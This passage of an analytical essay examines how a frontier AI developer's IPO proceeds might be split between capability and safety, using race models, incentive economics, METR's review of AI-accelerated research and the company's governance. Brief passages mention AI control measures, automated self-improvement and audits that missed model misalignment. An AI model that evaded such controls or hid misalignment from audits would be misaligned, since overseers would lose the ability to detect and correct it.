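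The researchers acknowledge that eleven firms are too few to settle the question, and the firms' prospects were very different from a frontier developer's. Investors value Anthropic at well over a trillion dollars because they expect its investments to be profitable. The closest match in the sample is probably Jamesbury, a maker of mechanical equipment that started building a factory for new products. Its investment rose by more than twice its award, and its market value rose by more than the award in the days around the announcement. Investors seemed to think it had a good project it couldn't previously afford. But Jamesbury lost value over the next three years by the researchers' measures.

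Unlike Anthropic, the lawsuit winners also received money that nobody had given them for a purpose. Anthropic's new shareholders bought their shares after reading that the company might spend the proceeds on compute, so they have little basis for complaining that managers diverted the money.

### Evidence since then

Ownership seems to affect what managers do. In a later study of cash shocks, firms whose managers owned large stakes were the least likely to expand and the most likely to pay down debt or save the money. There were also some signs that firms previously short of money invested more. Anthropic's seven co-founders held shares worth around $140 billion at the offering price, or 9% of the company. They would lose a great deal if the company wasted its money, but they have pledged to give most of their wealth away, so most of the loss would fall on charities.

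Premise 3 has become less accurate for American business as a whole. The Roosevelt Institute's *Disgorge the Cash* (2015) presents evidence that companies' productive investment was once strongly linked to their cash flow and borrowing, and that this link disappeared over the previous 30 years. More of the money went to shareholders instead. The institute considers this a bad development, but it shows that large companies do return cash.

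Jensen's ideas may have helped bring this about. Stulz (2025), in *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen*, credits him with influencing how American companies operate by making their governance more efficient. If boards learned to distrust managers with spare cash, the behaviour Jensen described would have become rarer.

The national figures are of little use for understanding young AI companies, however. *Agency Cost of Free Cash Flow, Capital Allocation, and Payouts* describes a stock market in which most of the value and earnings belong to companies in the "distribution phase", when they pay out what they earn. Anthropic is far from that phase. Alphabet seemed to have reached it, but then its AI plans grew so much that it was selling new shares.

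The direct evidence on premise 3 is mixed for frontier developers. Anthropic's cash balance barely changed in the third quarter, so it can hold cash. But its minimum purchase commitments had grown nearly fivefold in the first half of the year. Premise 3 therefore looks false for Anthropic over one year but likely to be true over five.

### AI research as an outlet for capital

The main objection to premise 4 used to be that capability research needs scarce people too. A developer that doubled its budget couldn't double its number of excellent researchers. If AI agents can do more of the work, developers can buy research labour directly, and the return on capability spending should fall more slowly as spending rises.

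Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that its core business plan is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems. The company also warned investors that it would lose to its rivals if it didn't achieve this. Companies tend to describe risks broadly in a prospectus, because investors can sue over the ones they leave out. Still, a firm that says its survival depends on automating research is likely to give that research high priority in its spending.

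The best outside evidence on how far this has gone is a review of Anthropic that METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, published on 5 November 2026. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and conducted about 15 interviews with staff. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, though AI companies give it access to their models.

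METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast, according to extracts in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The main public evidence is an index that combines many test scores. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

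METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the speed-up. According to Rodriguez's summary of the reasoning in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started it but couldn't explain why it lasted. METR's best guess was that the use of AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. On a simple reading, if the pace doubled, Anthropic would have been working at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI.

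Staff reported much bigger gains in informal polls. Users of the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered these answers very weak evidence, partly because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster to the same degree. For instance, if AI made 55% of the work 12 times as fast and didn't affect the other 45%, the work as a whole would go about twice as fast. Even infinitely fast agents would raise the pace to just 2.2 times, because the other 45% would still take as long as before.

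The index may also exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress may have been unusually slow in the period METR used for comparison, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's judgement. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the causes of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. That suggests Anthropic believes the methods are worth a lot of money, to itself and to its competitors.

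Premise 4, though, is about what another dollar would achieve. METR found that research had sped up, but it didn't test whether an extra $10 billion would speed it up further. It also saw no sign that shortages of compute, data or ideas would stop progress in the next 12 months, although it wasn't confident about this. That doesn't show that more money would have a high return, because an extra dollar achieves most when it removes a bottleneck. If Anthropic already has enough compute on order, the next block of chips could add fairly little.

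For now, the need for human researchers also limits how much money capability research can use well. McCandlish noted METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. METR learned that AI mostly speeds up research by assisting staff, though it saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. If that happens, capability research could quickly become able to use much more money well.

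Safety researchers can use the same agents, so automation doesn't have to favour capability. In the worked example, suppose automation doubles the value of a capability dollar to 3. If safety spending becomes no more valuable, the safety budget falls from $5 billion to $2 billion, even though no safety project has become less useful. If automation also doubles the value of every safety dollar, the safety budget stays at $5 billion. Safety may well gain less than capability, because many capability tasks have a clear score for agents to improve, and the most worrying safety problems often don't.

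Physical supply also sets a limit. *Pre-TAI Capital Deployment*, a wiki page from early 2026, roughly estimates that a large data centre costs $10 billion to $50 billion and takes two to four years to build. A developer with $100 billion can't turn it all into working chips within a year. But it can sign contracts for $100 billion of future capacity in a few weeks, and the money is then no longer available for anything else.

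It is harder to say whether the returns are good for shareholders. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% from the second quarter to the third, which Mowshowitz called disappointing by its standards. He blamed a period when its models had lost ground to competitors' models. If he's right, part of the return on capability spending comes from keeping customers the firm would otherwise lose. That return can stay high for a long time because rivals keep improving.

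### Other uses for the money

The argument needs every alternative to capability and safety to be unattractive, and some are more realistic than others.

A dividend is the most direct way to return money. If Anthropic paid out $50 billion, holders would get about $2.70 per fully diluted share, less than 3% of the first day's closing price. Mowshowitz headed his discussion of the prospectus's policy "There Will Be No Dividends", and it would be odd for a company to sell $91.6 billion of shares and then give half the money back. A dividend also wouldn't keep the money out of AI. Amazon and Google, which both develop competing models, had a combined stake worth about a fifth of Anthropic at the offering price. They would receive around $10 billion of the $50 billion if Amazon had converted its notes.

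In a buyback, a company purchases its own shares, which leaves each remaining shareholder with a larger percentage of the company. Managers often find this easier than a dividend because investors don't expect it to continue. Jensen pointed out that share prices tend to fall sharply when a company cuts its dividend. A developer that pays its staff in shares may also want to buy some back to limit the number outstanding. A frontier developer seems most likely to choose buybacks as its first form of payout, but not while it needs to sell new shares to build data centres.

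Raising less would prevent the surplus from arising. If Anthropic had left out the option that let its underwriters buy 147 million extra shares, it would have about $12 billion less to allocate. A firm that trusted investors to fund it again next year could raise money only as its safety and product plans required. Few managers would take that risk in an industry where sentiment changes so fast, and the fear that leads them to hold cash also leads them to raise more than they need. Raising less would also leave a firm with less money to cover its expenses during a pause.

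Reserves are the strongest alternative in the short run, since developers already hold them. But management would have to leave them unspent every year, even when a competitor has just released a better model. A board could make this easier by setting aside part of the cash for withdrawals and delays and requiring a separate vote to use it for anything else.

A single acquisition can use up tens of billions, if regulators allow it and there is something worth buying. The evidence from the oil companies and the lawsuit winners suggests that cash-rich managers are too keen on acquisitions. Jensen saw a benefit even in the bad ones, because the cash went to the other company's shareholders instead of into more dry wells. In AI, the effect on capability depends on the target. Buying a rival's research team adds capability, while buying a security company may make the developer's models harder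 to steal.

Capacity for existing customers is probably the strongest competing use for the money. Anthropic's customers already want more compute than it can supply, and the return on serving them comes sooner and is easier to predict than the return on research. Spending on this capacity doesn't in itself make models more capable, but if demand is weaker than expected, the chips Anthropic rents to serve customers this year can train a new model next year.

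## Private and social returns to safety under competition

The firm in the worked example stopped paying for safety once another dollar was worth more to it elsewhere. If other people would suffer most of the harm, a firm that follows this rule spends too little on safety. Suppose a $10 billion measure would cut the chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. The catastrophe would wipe out a firm worth $1.5 trillion, roughly Anthropic's value at its offering price, and would cost society $100 trillion in all. A firm that counted only its own losses would reject the measure, because it would reduce those expected losses by only $1.5 billion, even though it would reduce society's by $100 billion.

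| | Loss in a catastrophe | Expected saving | Saving minus cost | Smallest cut in risk worth $10bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | $1.5tn | $1.5bn | −$8.5bn | 0.67 points |
| Society | $100tn | $100bn | +$90bn | 0.01 points |

Owners who think only of their shares would turn the measure down, although it would repay society ten times over.

Much of the gap comes from limited liability. Shareholders can lose their investment, but they owe nothing for harm the company can't pay for. Real owners have other reasons to care, since they would have to live through the catastrophe, and a pension fund with shares in thousands of companies would lose money on nearly all of them. The $1.5 billion is therefore probably too low, but it would have to be almost seven times as high for the owners to approve the measure.

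A firm also captures only part of the benefit its models provide. If a safety measure delays a useful model, the delay reduces the measure's social return by what people lose while waiting. A measure that only costs money doesn't require this adjustment.

### Racing to be first

Competition can lower safety even when the developer would lose everything it cares about in a disaster. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

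A team scores 1 if it builds a successful AI and 0 if any team causes a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team scores 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. The parameter µ sets how much skill matters. At µ = 2, skill can put a team up to 2 points ahead, while dropping every precaution gains it only 1 point.

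Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one of n teams cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win, so the cut gains it εse/µ. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut only adds risk, which costs it ε/n. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

s = µ / (en), or 1 if that is smaller

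If each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams take the biggest risks, because they can't win otherwise. If every team knows every capability, the leader always wins, but it has to keep the runner-up from cutting safety to overtake it. With a lead of Δ, the runner-up could overtake by setting its safety Δ lower than the leader's. This stops being worthwhile once the leader lowers its safety to Δ/e. With a lead of 0.3 and e = 1, the leader sets its safety at 0.3 and accepts a 70% chance of disaster.

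The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster when µ = 2:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, enmity between teams and additional teams both raise the risk, as most people would expect. More surprisingly, so does knowing about capabilities. The risk is always lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. But when capability matters less, the risk can be slightly lower if teams know everyone's capability than if they know only their own. With µ = 1, e = 0.5 and five teams, the risk is 67% if teams know everyone's capability and 72% if they know only their own.

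Extra teams can also lower the risk in one case, when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, because a larger field makes it more likely that the winner is strong enough to be careful. At µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between teams and encouraging them to merge. Today's developers are probably closest to the last column, since they can test one another's released systems. But Armstrong and colleagues model a single race without customers, whereas today's developers release a new system every few months and can lose customers after an accident.

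### Sharing the danger

Armstrong's teams cut safety because they want to win, while the owners in the opening example underspend on it because others bear most of the harm. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) combines both incentives in one model and compares them.

Three labs each choose how much compute to spend on capability research. Faster research brings a lab's most advanced model sooner, but leaves less time to learn how to make it safe. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. Slowing down by a month lowers the hazard, meaning the accumulated danger of catastrophe, and Gan works out how big that reduction must be before a lab accepts the delay:

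hurdle = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here N is the number of labs and r is the monthly discount rate, the cost of getting paid later. The prize for commercial leadership makes up a share π of the industry's value, and κ measures how much a month's lead improves a lab's odds of winning it. With Gan's numbers, the hurdle is 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3% a month. Under a rule that bound all three labs, the delay would be worthwhile for a reduction of just 0.25%, because the decision would take the whole danger into account and one of the labs would win the prize anyway.

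| | Compute spent on capability research | Time to the most advanced model | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

These figures illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ so that racing labs would spend half their compute on research. The prize's large role is partly a result of that choice. With a starting risk of 25%, the hurdle falls from 33 to about 7 times the common rule's. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers that give median risks of only 5% to 10%. If the starting risk is below about 12%, no value of κ makes labs race at the assumed speed, so a sceptic about catastrophe has little reason to accept the model's numbers.

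The common rule also maximises only the labs' payoff. Gan leaves out what the public would gain from having better AI sooner and what it would lose in a catastrophe.

### When cheaper safety buys more speed

If developers underspend on safety, lowering its cost could help, but it may not always make AI safer. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) examines this question for safety breakthroughs. Modeling Cooperation, the group that built the app with Trager, explains that a breakthrough lets a company build a model that performs as well as before with less risk, or push performance higher and accept some of the old risk again. Economists call the second response risk compensation. Drivers may respond the same way to seat belts, but a company also worries that its rivals will use the breakthrough to get ahead.

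In the model, competition can cancel the whole benefit of a safety advance, because companies may use the added safety to push performance further. Companies already pushing performance as far as they practically can are unable to do this, so a small advance does the most good among reckless companies and may do very little among moderately careful ones. The advance could raise total risk, but only under restrictive assumptions that Modeling Cooperation thinks are highly unlikely to hold in practice.

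In Gan's model, the same effect cancels only part of the benefit of a safety improvement. When safety research becomes 25% more productive, the risk would fall from 75% to 63% if labs kept their old pace. Racing labs instead raise their research share from 50% to 61%, so the risk falls only to 66%. Across all the improvements Gan tested, faster racing offset between 26% and 34% of the benefit.

Safety research can also lead a company to release a model it would otherwise have held back. *When is AI safety research harmful* points out that a company may hold a model back only until its risk falls to a level that is still far too high for society. Suppose a release would earn the $1.5 trillion firm $30 billion. Its owners would accept a risk of catastrophe of up to 2%, so they would hold back a model with a 3% risk. If safety research cuts the risk to 1%, they release the model, and society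 faces an expected loss of $1 trillion that it would otherwise have avoided. This argument requires that the firm really would have waited and that no rival who is less careful was about to release something similar. If the 3% model would have been released anyway, the research clearly reduced the expected loss.

Safety work funded by donors can also replace work that firms would have paid for themselves. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* assumes a firm funds safety until the next dollar would earn more in capability. In the earlier example, the firm with a $100 billion budget stopped at $5 billion. If donors paid for $2 billion of the same work, the firm would spend only $3 billion on safety and move the other $2 billion to capability. Total safety spending wouldn't rise until donors had given more than $5 billion.

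The harm from freeing up this money is small, according to the post, because safety budgets are small. The argument also applies only to work that developers want for commercial reasons. Research on dangers that don't yet reduce their sales, or on ways to verify a treaty, would replace little of their own spending. Outsiders also sometimes discover a method that makes a firm's own safety spending more useful, which could lead it to spend more. The post includes no measurements of the size of the displacement.

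Its author also argues that visible accidents make companies and governments more careful, so work that prevents small accidents may remove the pressure to prepare for large ones. Control measures that keep today's models in check might therefore do more good if developers held them back until models became dangerous enough to need them. Waiting would be a big gamble, because governments may react too little or too late, as the author concedes, and a company that waited would need to know when its models had become dangerous. Anthropic's audits missed serious misalignment in 2026, so it's hard to be confident that anyone would know in time.

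### Customers who pay for safety

The race models leave out business customers, who have good reasons to want safe AI. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) works out how much safety their demand would produce. In one example, competing travel agencies use the same provider's chatbot. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers or it gets a fine. Agencies will therefore pay higher fees for a safer chatbot, so the provider can profit from safety even if nobody blames it for an accident.

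The provider first decides how much safety training to do, and then bargains over fees with each agency. The agencies decide how much training to add themselves, and then compete for travellers. An agency's cost per unit of sales is

a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

where n is the provider's safety data and k is the agency's own. The number ρ, between 0 and 1, shows how well the provider's general data suits the agency's work. A higher β means that the model learns more easily, b is the cost that more data can reduce, and a is the cost that would remain however much data they used.

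Each agency has a target for the total. If the target is 100 units and the provider's work is worth 60 to the agency, the agency adds 40. If the provider's work is worth 80, the agency adds 20. This is the same displacement as between donors and developers. Extra work by the provider never reduces the total, but it raises the total only once the provider's work alone exceeds the agencies' target.

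Competition between agencies raises that target. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from the others, so each invests more in safety than would maximise their combined profits. For five agencies with moderately similar products (a similarity of 0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and β = 1, the target is about 1.5 times higher according to the formulas. Rivalry has the opposite effect in Armstrong's model, where teams cut safety to beat their rivals.

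More competition doesn't always increase safety, though. It also reduces each agency's sales, so each agency saves less by preventing accidents. Adding agencies can therefore lower total safety at first. Once there are enough agencies, the provider does all the safety work itself, because one improvement benefits every customer. From then on, each new agency raises total safety.

The provider may still invest too little, because it has to share the benefit. Suppose an improvement costs $60 million and is worth $10 million to each of ten agencies, or $100 million in total. If the provider can bargain for only half the benefit, it would collect $50 million, so it doesn't make the improvement. The agencies would be better off paying more, but each bargains separately, after the provider has decided whether to invest.

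Tsoy assumes that all the agencies are alike, that AI doesn't let one of them drive out the rest, and that safety training doesn't make the AI model less useful. Adding rival providers lowers fees without changing safety investment, as long as customers find it costly to switch. Most importantly, the analysis is restricted to frequent, fairly small accidents and excludes catastrophes. A travel agency will pay for a chatbot that gives fewer wrong answers, but it has no special reason to pay for protection against an engineered pandemic.

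Some failures, such as an AI agent breaking into other companies' systems, worry both customers and people who fear catastrophe. The business customers who supply most of Anthropic's revenue can often leave with little notice, so customer demand should push developers hard to control their agents. It gives them much less reason to check whether a model that behaves well now might misbehave later.

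### Audits, fines, liability and subsidies

Tsoy also compares ways for a government to raise safety investment, and assumes that it can enforce them perfectly:

| Remedy | Effect on safety | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Audit that requires a minimum from the provider | Total rises or stays the same, though customers may do less themselves | If too strict, the provider may leave the market |
| Minimum standard for customers' products | No effect below what they already do; above that, total rises | Customers may stop using AI |
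| Higher fines for accidents | Total rises | Lower profits and slower adoption |
| Subsidies for safety work | Total rises, if the money goes to whoever would add the next improvement | Costs public money |

Moving existing liability from customers to the provider changes only the fees, because the provider passes the cost on. New liability makes accidents more expensive for the provider, which encourages safety work, but it also makes the whole business less profitable, which discourages safety work. The first effect is stronger if safety work can prevent most of the accidents.

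Results from other models are less encouraging for weak rules and subsidies. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, found that a weak standard imposed only on the firms that adapt a model can reduce safety, while stronger and better-placed rules can benefit everyone they apply to. Tsoy doesn't find this effect, and attributes the difference to their simpler cost model and lack of competition and bargaining. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that subsidies for developers that care more about safety don't reliably promote safety when those developers differ little from their competitors.

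Fines and liability have a more basic problem with catastrophes, because the owners in the opening example already lose everything and a larger fine wouldn't change their decision. The firm's whole value would cover only 1.5% of the damage. A subsidy of slightly more than $8.5 billion would get the firm to adopt the measure, and the benefit to society would still exceed the measure's full cost by about $90 billion. A legal requirement would also work if the government knew what to require and could check that the firm complied.

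### Acting alone or with the industry

Anthropic's conduct in 2026 is a rough test of these models. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how it will handle catastrophic risk as its AI systems improve. In the first version, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its systems reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. The company justified the change mainly by citing a collective action problem, in which the danger depends on what every frontier developer does.

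Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause development if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) opens with recommendations for the whole industry and has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. It also provides for risk reports and outside review of them. In April, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, the power to request such reviews and approve the reviewers.

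The size of this retreat depends on what the old policy promised. In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter accepted that an earlier piece about such commitments relied mainly on changing public policy and allowed for escape clauses. But the piece also said developers would delay "if needed", and the commenter thought it would be odd to read that as a promise to delay only if everyone else did.

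In September, Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match that, according to ANI. The prospectus repeated Anthropic's position in October. Mowshowitz interprets it to mean that Anthropic will accept the evaluators whatever others do, but thinks the rest of the plan has to cover the whole industry. He also thinks the prospectus understates both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

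Gan's model gives Anthropic a serious argument. If one of the three labs adopts the common rule's pace by itself, the others slow only from 50% research to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, about 27% of the reduction the labs would achieve together. Applying Gan's payoff formula to these cases shows who gains (every lab's expected payoff in the full race is set at 100):

| | Labs that restrain themselves | Labs that race | Chance of catastrophe |
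|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | – | 100 | 75% |
| One restrains itself, two race | 80 | 210 | 57% |
| All three restrain themselves | 330 | – | 6% |
| Two restrain themselves, one races at 50% | 110 | 470 | 39% |

A lab that slows down alone loses about a fifth of its expected payoff, and its rivals' payoffs roughly double. It would finish about four years after them and have around a 1% chance of winning the prize. Anthropic could add that a lab so far behind would have little influence on how others build powerful AI and no advanced models of its own to study.

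Critics can use the same table to argue for restraint. If a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, cutting its probability from 75% to 57% is worth $18 trillion to society, far more than any of these companies is worth. Anthropic's argument explains why restraint is bad for Anthropic, but a company that says it puts the public first should sometimes accept that. Every other developer can make the same argument, and if they all do, nobody slows down. Altman's pledge also suggests that one developer acting alone can lead others to follow, at least when the step requires little sacrifice.

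A company also has options between racing and stopping. It could promise to slow down as soon as named rivals make the same promise and let outsiders check. It would give up nothing until they did. It could also give up a few weeks of its lead instead of four years.

Anthropic's choices fit the models fairly well. It acts alone where the cost is modest and customers may value the result, and waits for others where it could fall behind competitors. The 2026 pauses are a partial exception, although the developers may have had commercial reasons for those too. One company's behaviour can't show whether commercial incentives drive its choices, because a firm that sincerely believed unilateral restraint was useless would have acted in much the same way as one that found the belief convenient.

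In Gan's model, the case for coordinated pacing is strong because each lab does more than three times as well under a common rule as in a race. But a lab that secretly broke the rule would do better still, so a pledge without inspection probably wouldn't last. Competition law is another obstacle. Agreeing to slow research is different from agreeing to raise prices, but companies that meet to discuss either risk an antitrust case. Foreign developers also might not join.

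Gan finds one alternative that needs no limit on speed, which is for every lab to publish its capability findings immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and each would bear the full danger of its own research. In practice, labs would probably publish late and keep their best work private, and foreign rivals would read whatever they published.

The closest thing to a common rule so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. It calls for each company to have internal safety controls, a team to check that they work, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. It is voluntary, has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI. Gan estimates that if such audits raised every lab's safety share from 5% of compute to 25%, and racing labs put all their remaining compute into capability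 research, the risk would fall from 75% to about 54%. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the risk would be about 4%.

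## Who has the power to direct the money

Someone with authority has to approve a developer's decision to hold back a model, build up a reserve or order more chips. The people with that authority don't always own much of the company. At Anthropic, a trust that will never receive any of the profits chooses most of the company's directors. Amazon and Google have claims on about a fifth of the company, through notes and shares that generally carry no vote.

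In an ordinary American company, shareholders elect the directors, who hire the chief executive and approve the largest plans. Shareholders can't normally order the board to adopt a particular budget, but they can elect different directors and vote down the few decisions that need their approval, such as a merger or a change to the company's charter. Anyone who wants to change how a developer spends its money therefore needs influence over its board.

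### Permission to put safety first

Ordinary company law gives directors considerable room to pay for safety. Courts in Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, rarely overturn a decision by well-informed directors who had nothing personal to gain from it. Directors could justify delaying a dangerous model by arguing that an accident would cost shareholders more in the long run. They risk losing in court if they openly reject shareholder value as the goal. In 2010, a Delaware court struck down a takeover defence at Craigslist, the classified advertising site, because its founders were using it to protect the site's community culture rather than shareholder value.

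Delaware law requires the directors of a public benefit corporation to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and its stated benefit is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term good. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that Anthropic warns investors it may delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of this benefit, even if the share price suffers.

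The law doesn't set how much weight each interest should get, so directors may put safety first but have no duty to do so. The $10 billion measure from the previous section would save society $100 billion and cost the owners a net $8.5 billion. Anthropic's directors could lawfully either approve it or turn it down after reading a report on it and discussing it.

Only shareholders can sue over the balancing duty, and they must together own at least 2% of the company. If the company is listed, $2 million of stock is enough when that is less than 2%. Before the listing, 2% of Anthropic would have been worth about $22 billion at the offering price. Now the threshold is about 24,100 shares, which a charity worried about AI could buy in order to sue.

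A shareholder lawsuit over the directors' choice would probably lose. Directors meet the standard if they were informed, had no conflict of interest and made a choice that some sensible person could approve. Owning the company's shares doesn't count as a conflict by itself. Most shareholders also have little reason to pay for a lawsuit whose main benefit would go to the public, and people harmed by the company can't sue under this law unless they own shares. These obstacles probably explain why such cases are rare.

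Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that public benefit status doesn't make directors accountable to the wider public or give them a reason to act in the public's interest. Anthropic created the Trust in 2023 to address this.

### Anthropic's five kinds of share

Anthropic's listing left it with five classes of common stock, which Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, and NDTV Profit describe:

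| Class | Main holders | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the co-founders | Yes | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, unless the law requires one |
| F (one share) | Founder LLC, a company that belongs to the seven co-founders | No | 50.1% on general matters |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects and removes four of the seven directors |
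| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Limited matters only |

The Class F share's votes rise in proportion to the number of Class A shares. If the Class A shares carry 998 million votes, the Class F share carries 1,002 million. Anthropic can therefore sell any amount of stock without weakening the founders' majority.

Each founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, so any four of the seven can direct the Class F share, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. Dario Amodei can't do so alone. If the founders can't reach a majority, the Class F votes generally divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes. If one founder left and the other six split evenly, public shareholders could therefore decide the result.

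According to Lichtenberg, each founder can also give away 98% of their shares and keep a say over Class F. The seven founders owned about 9% of Anthropic at the listing. If each kept only the remaining 2% of their shares, four of them, with about 0.1% of the company between them, could decide every general shareholder vote.

With their majority, the founders also decide who fills the three board seats that the Trust doesn't. Public shareholders have no vote on the other four. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports that, according to the prospectus, the structure could hinder unwanted takeovers and the removal of directors by shareholder vote. Two people familiar with the plan had told The Information, for *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, that the plan was meant partly to protect the founders from outside shareholders.

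If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, a further 450-day period begins, after which Anthropic takes back the Class F share without payment, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. Class A shareholders would then elect three directors, and the Trust would still choose the other four. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board would also divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms. An investor who bought a majority of the Class A shares would therefore need several years to win all three seats.

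### What the Trust can do

The Trust has no direct say over Anthropic's budget. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the S-1 denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. They choose directors and give advice. They can't dismiss Dario Amodei themselves, but they can choose directors who will.

If the trustees thought Anthropic should spend another $10 billion on safety, they could ask the four directors they elect to support it. If those directors refused, the trustees could replace them with people who agreed, and the new majority could change the budget or the chief executive. The threat of replacement is powerful in a dispute about who should run the company, but much less useful for getting the interpretability team more chips next month.

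The Trust's control of the board also works only if the trustees fill their seats. Anthropic announced on 14 April 2026 that directors chosen by the Trust had become a majority of the board. One of them, Jay Kreps, stepped down on 22 May, as the business ethicist Kingston noted. His seat was still empty on 7 October, leaving three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*). Under the charter at the time, the chief executive could break a tie, so Dario Amodei would have decided the outcome if the board had split along those lines.

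The trustees' expertise also matters, because someone has to notice if a safety budget is too small. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke; and Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. In late October, Lichtenberg reported that a fifth seat was empty. Before Stubbs joined, Kingston thought the Trust covered foreign policy and economic disruption well, but the risk of people losing control of AI less well. Mowshowitz considers it a good governance body, but not an AI safety body. Trustees can hire advisers, so a gap in their expertise may be easier to fix than a gap in their powers.

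According to loops' account of who elected whom, the Trust chose both members of the board's safety and risk committee. They are Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. A different committee nominates directors, and its members include Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and one of its founders. Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to nominate candidates, but it exempts a "controlled company", in which one person or group can elect most of the board. Anthropic qualifies because the Trust, an independent body, has that power, so Amodei can help choose the candidates.

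### Who can overrule the Trust

Before the listing, Anthropic had disclosed that large enough majorities of its shareholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent, but had not published the thresholds. Critics worried that Amazon and Google might one day reach those thresholds. loops found no such power in the company's charter. Shareholders needed supermajorities in several classes and the Trust's consent to turn its special share into ordinary stock. loops concluded that any way to dismantle the Trust had to be in its separate trust agreement, which wasn't public.

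Mowshowitz concluded from the S-1 that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. On that reading, the founders' 50.1% isn't enough by itself. Employees vote through Class E, which Popular AI describes as a vote on specified protections. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had earlier reported plans to let employees break ties on some corporate issues.

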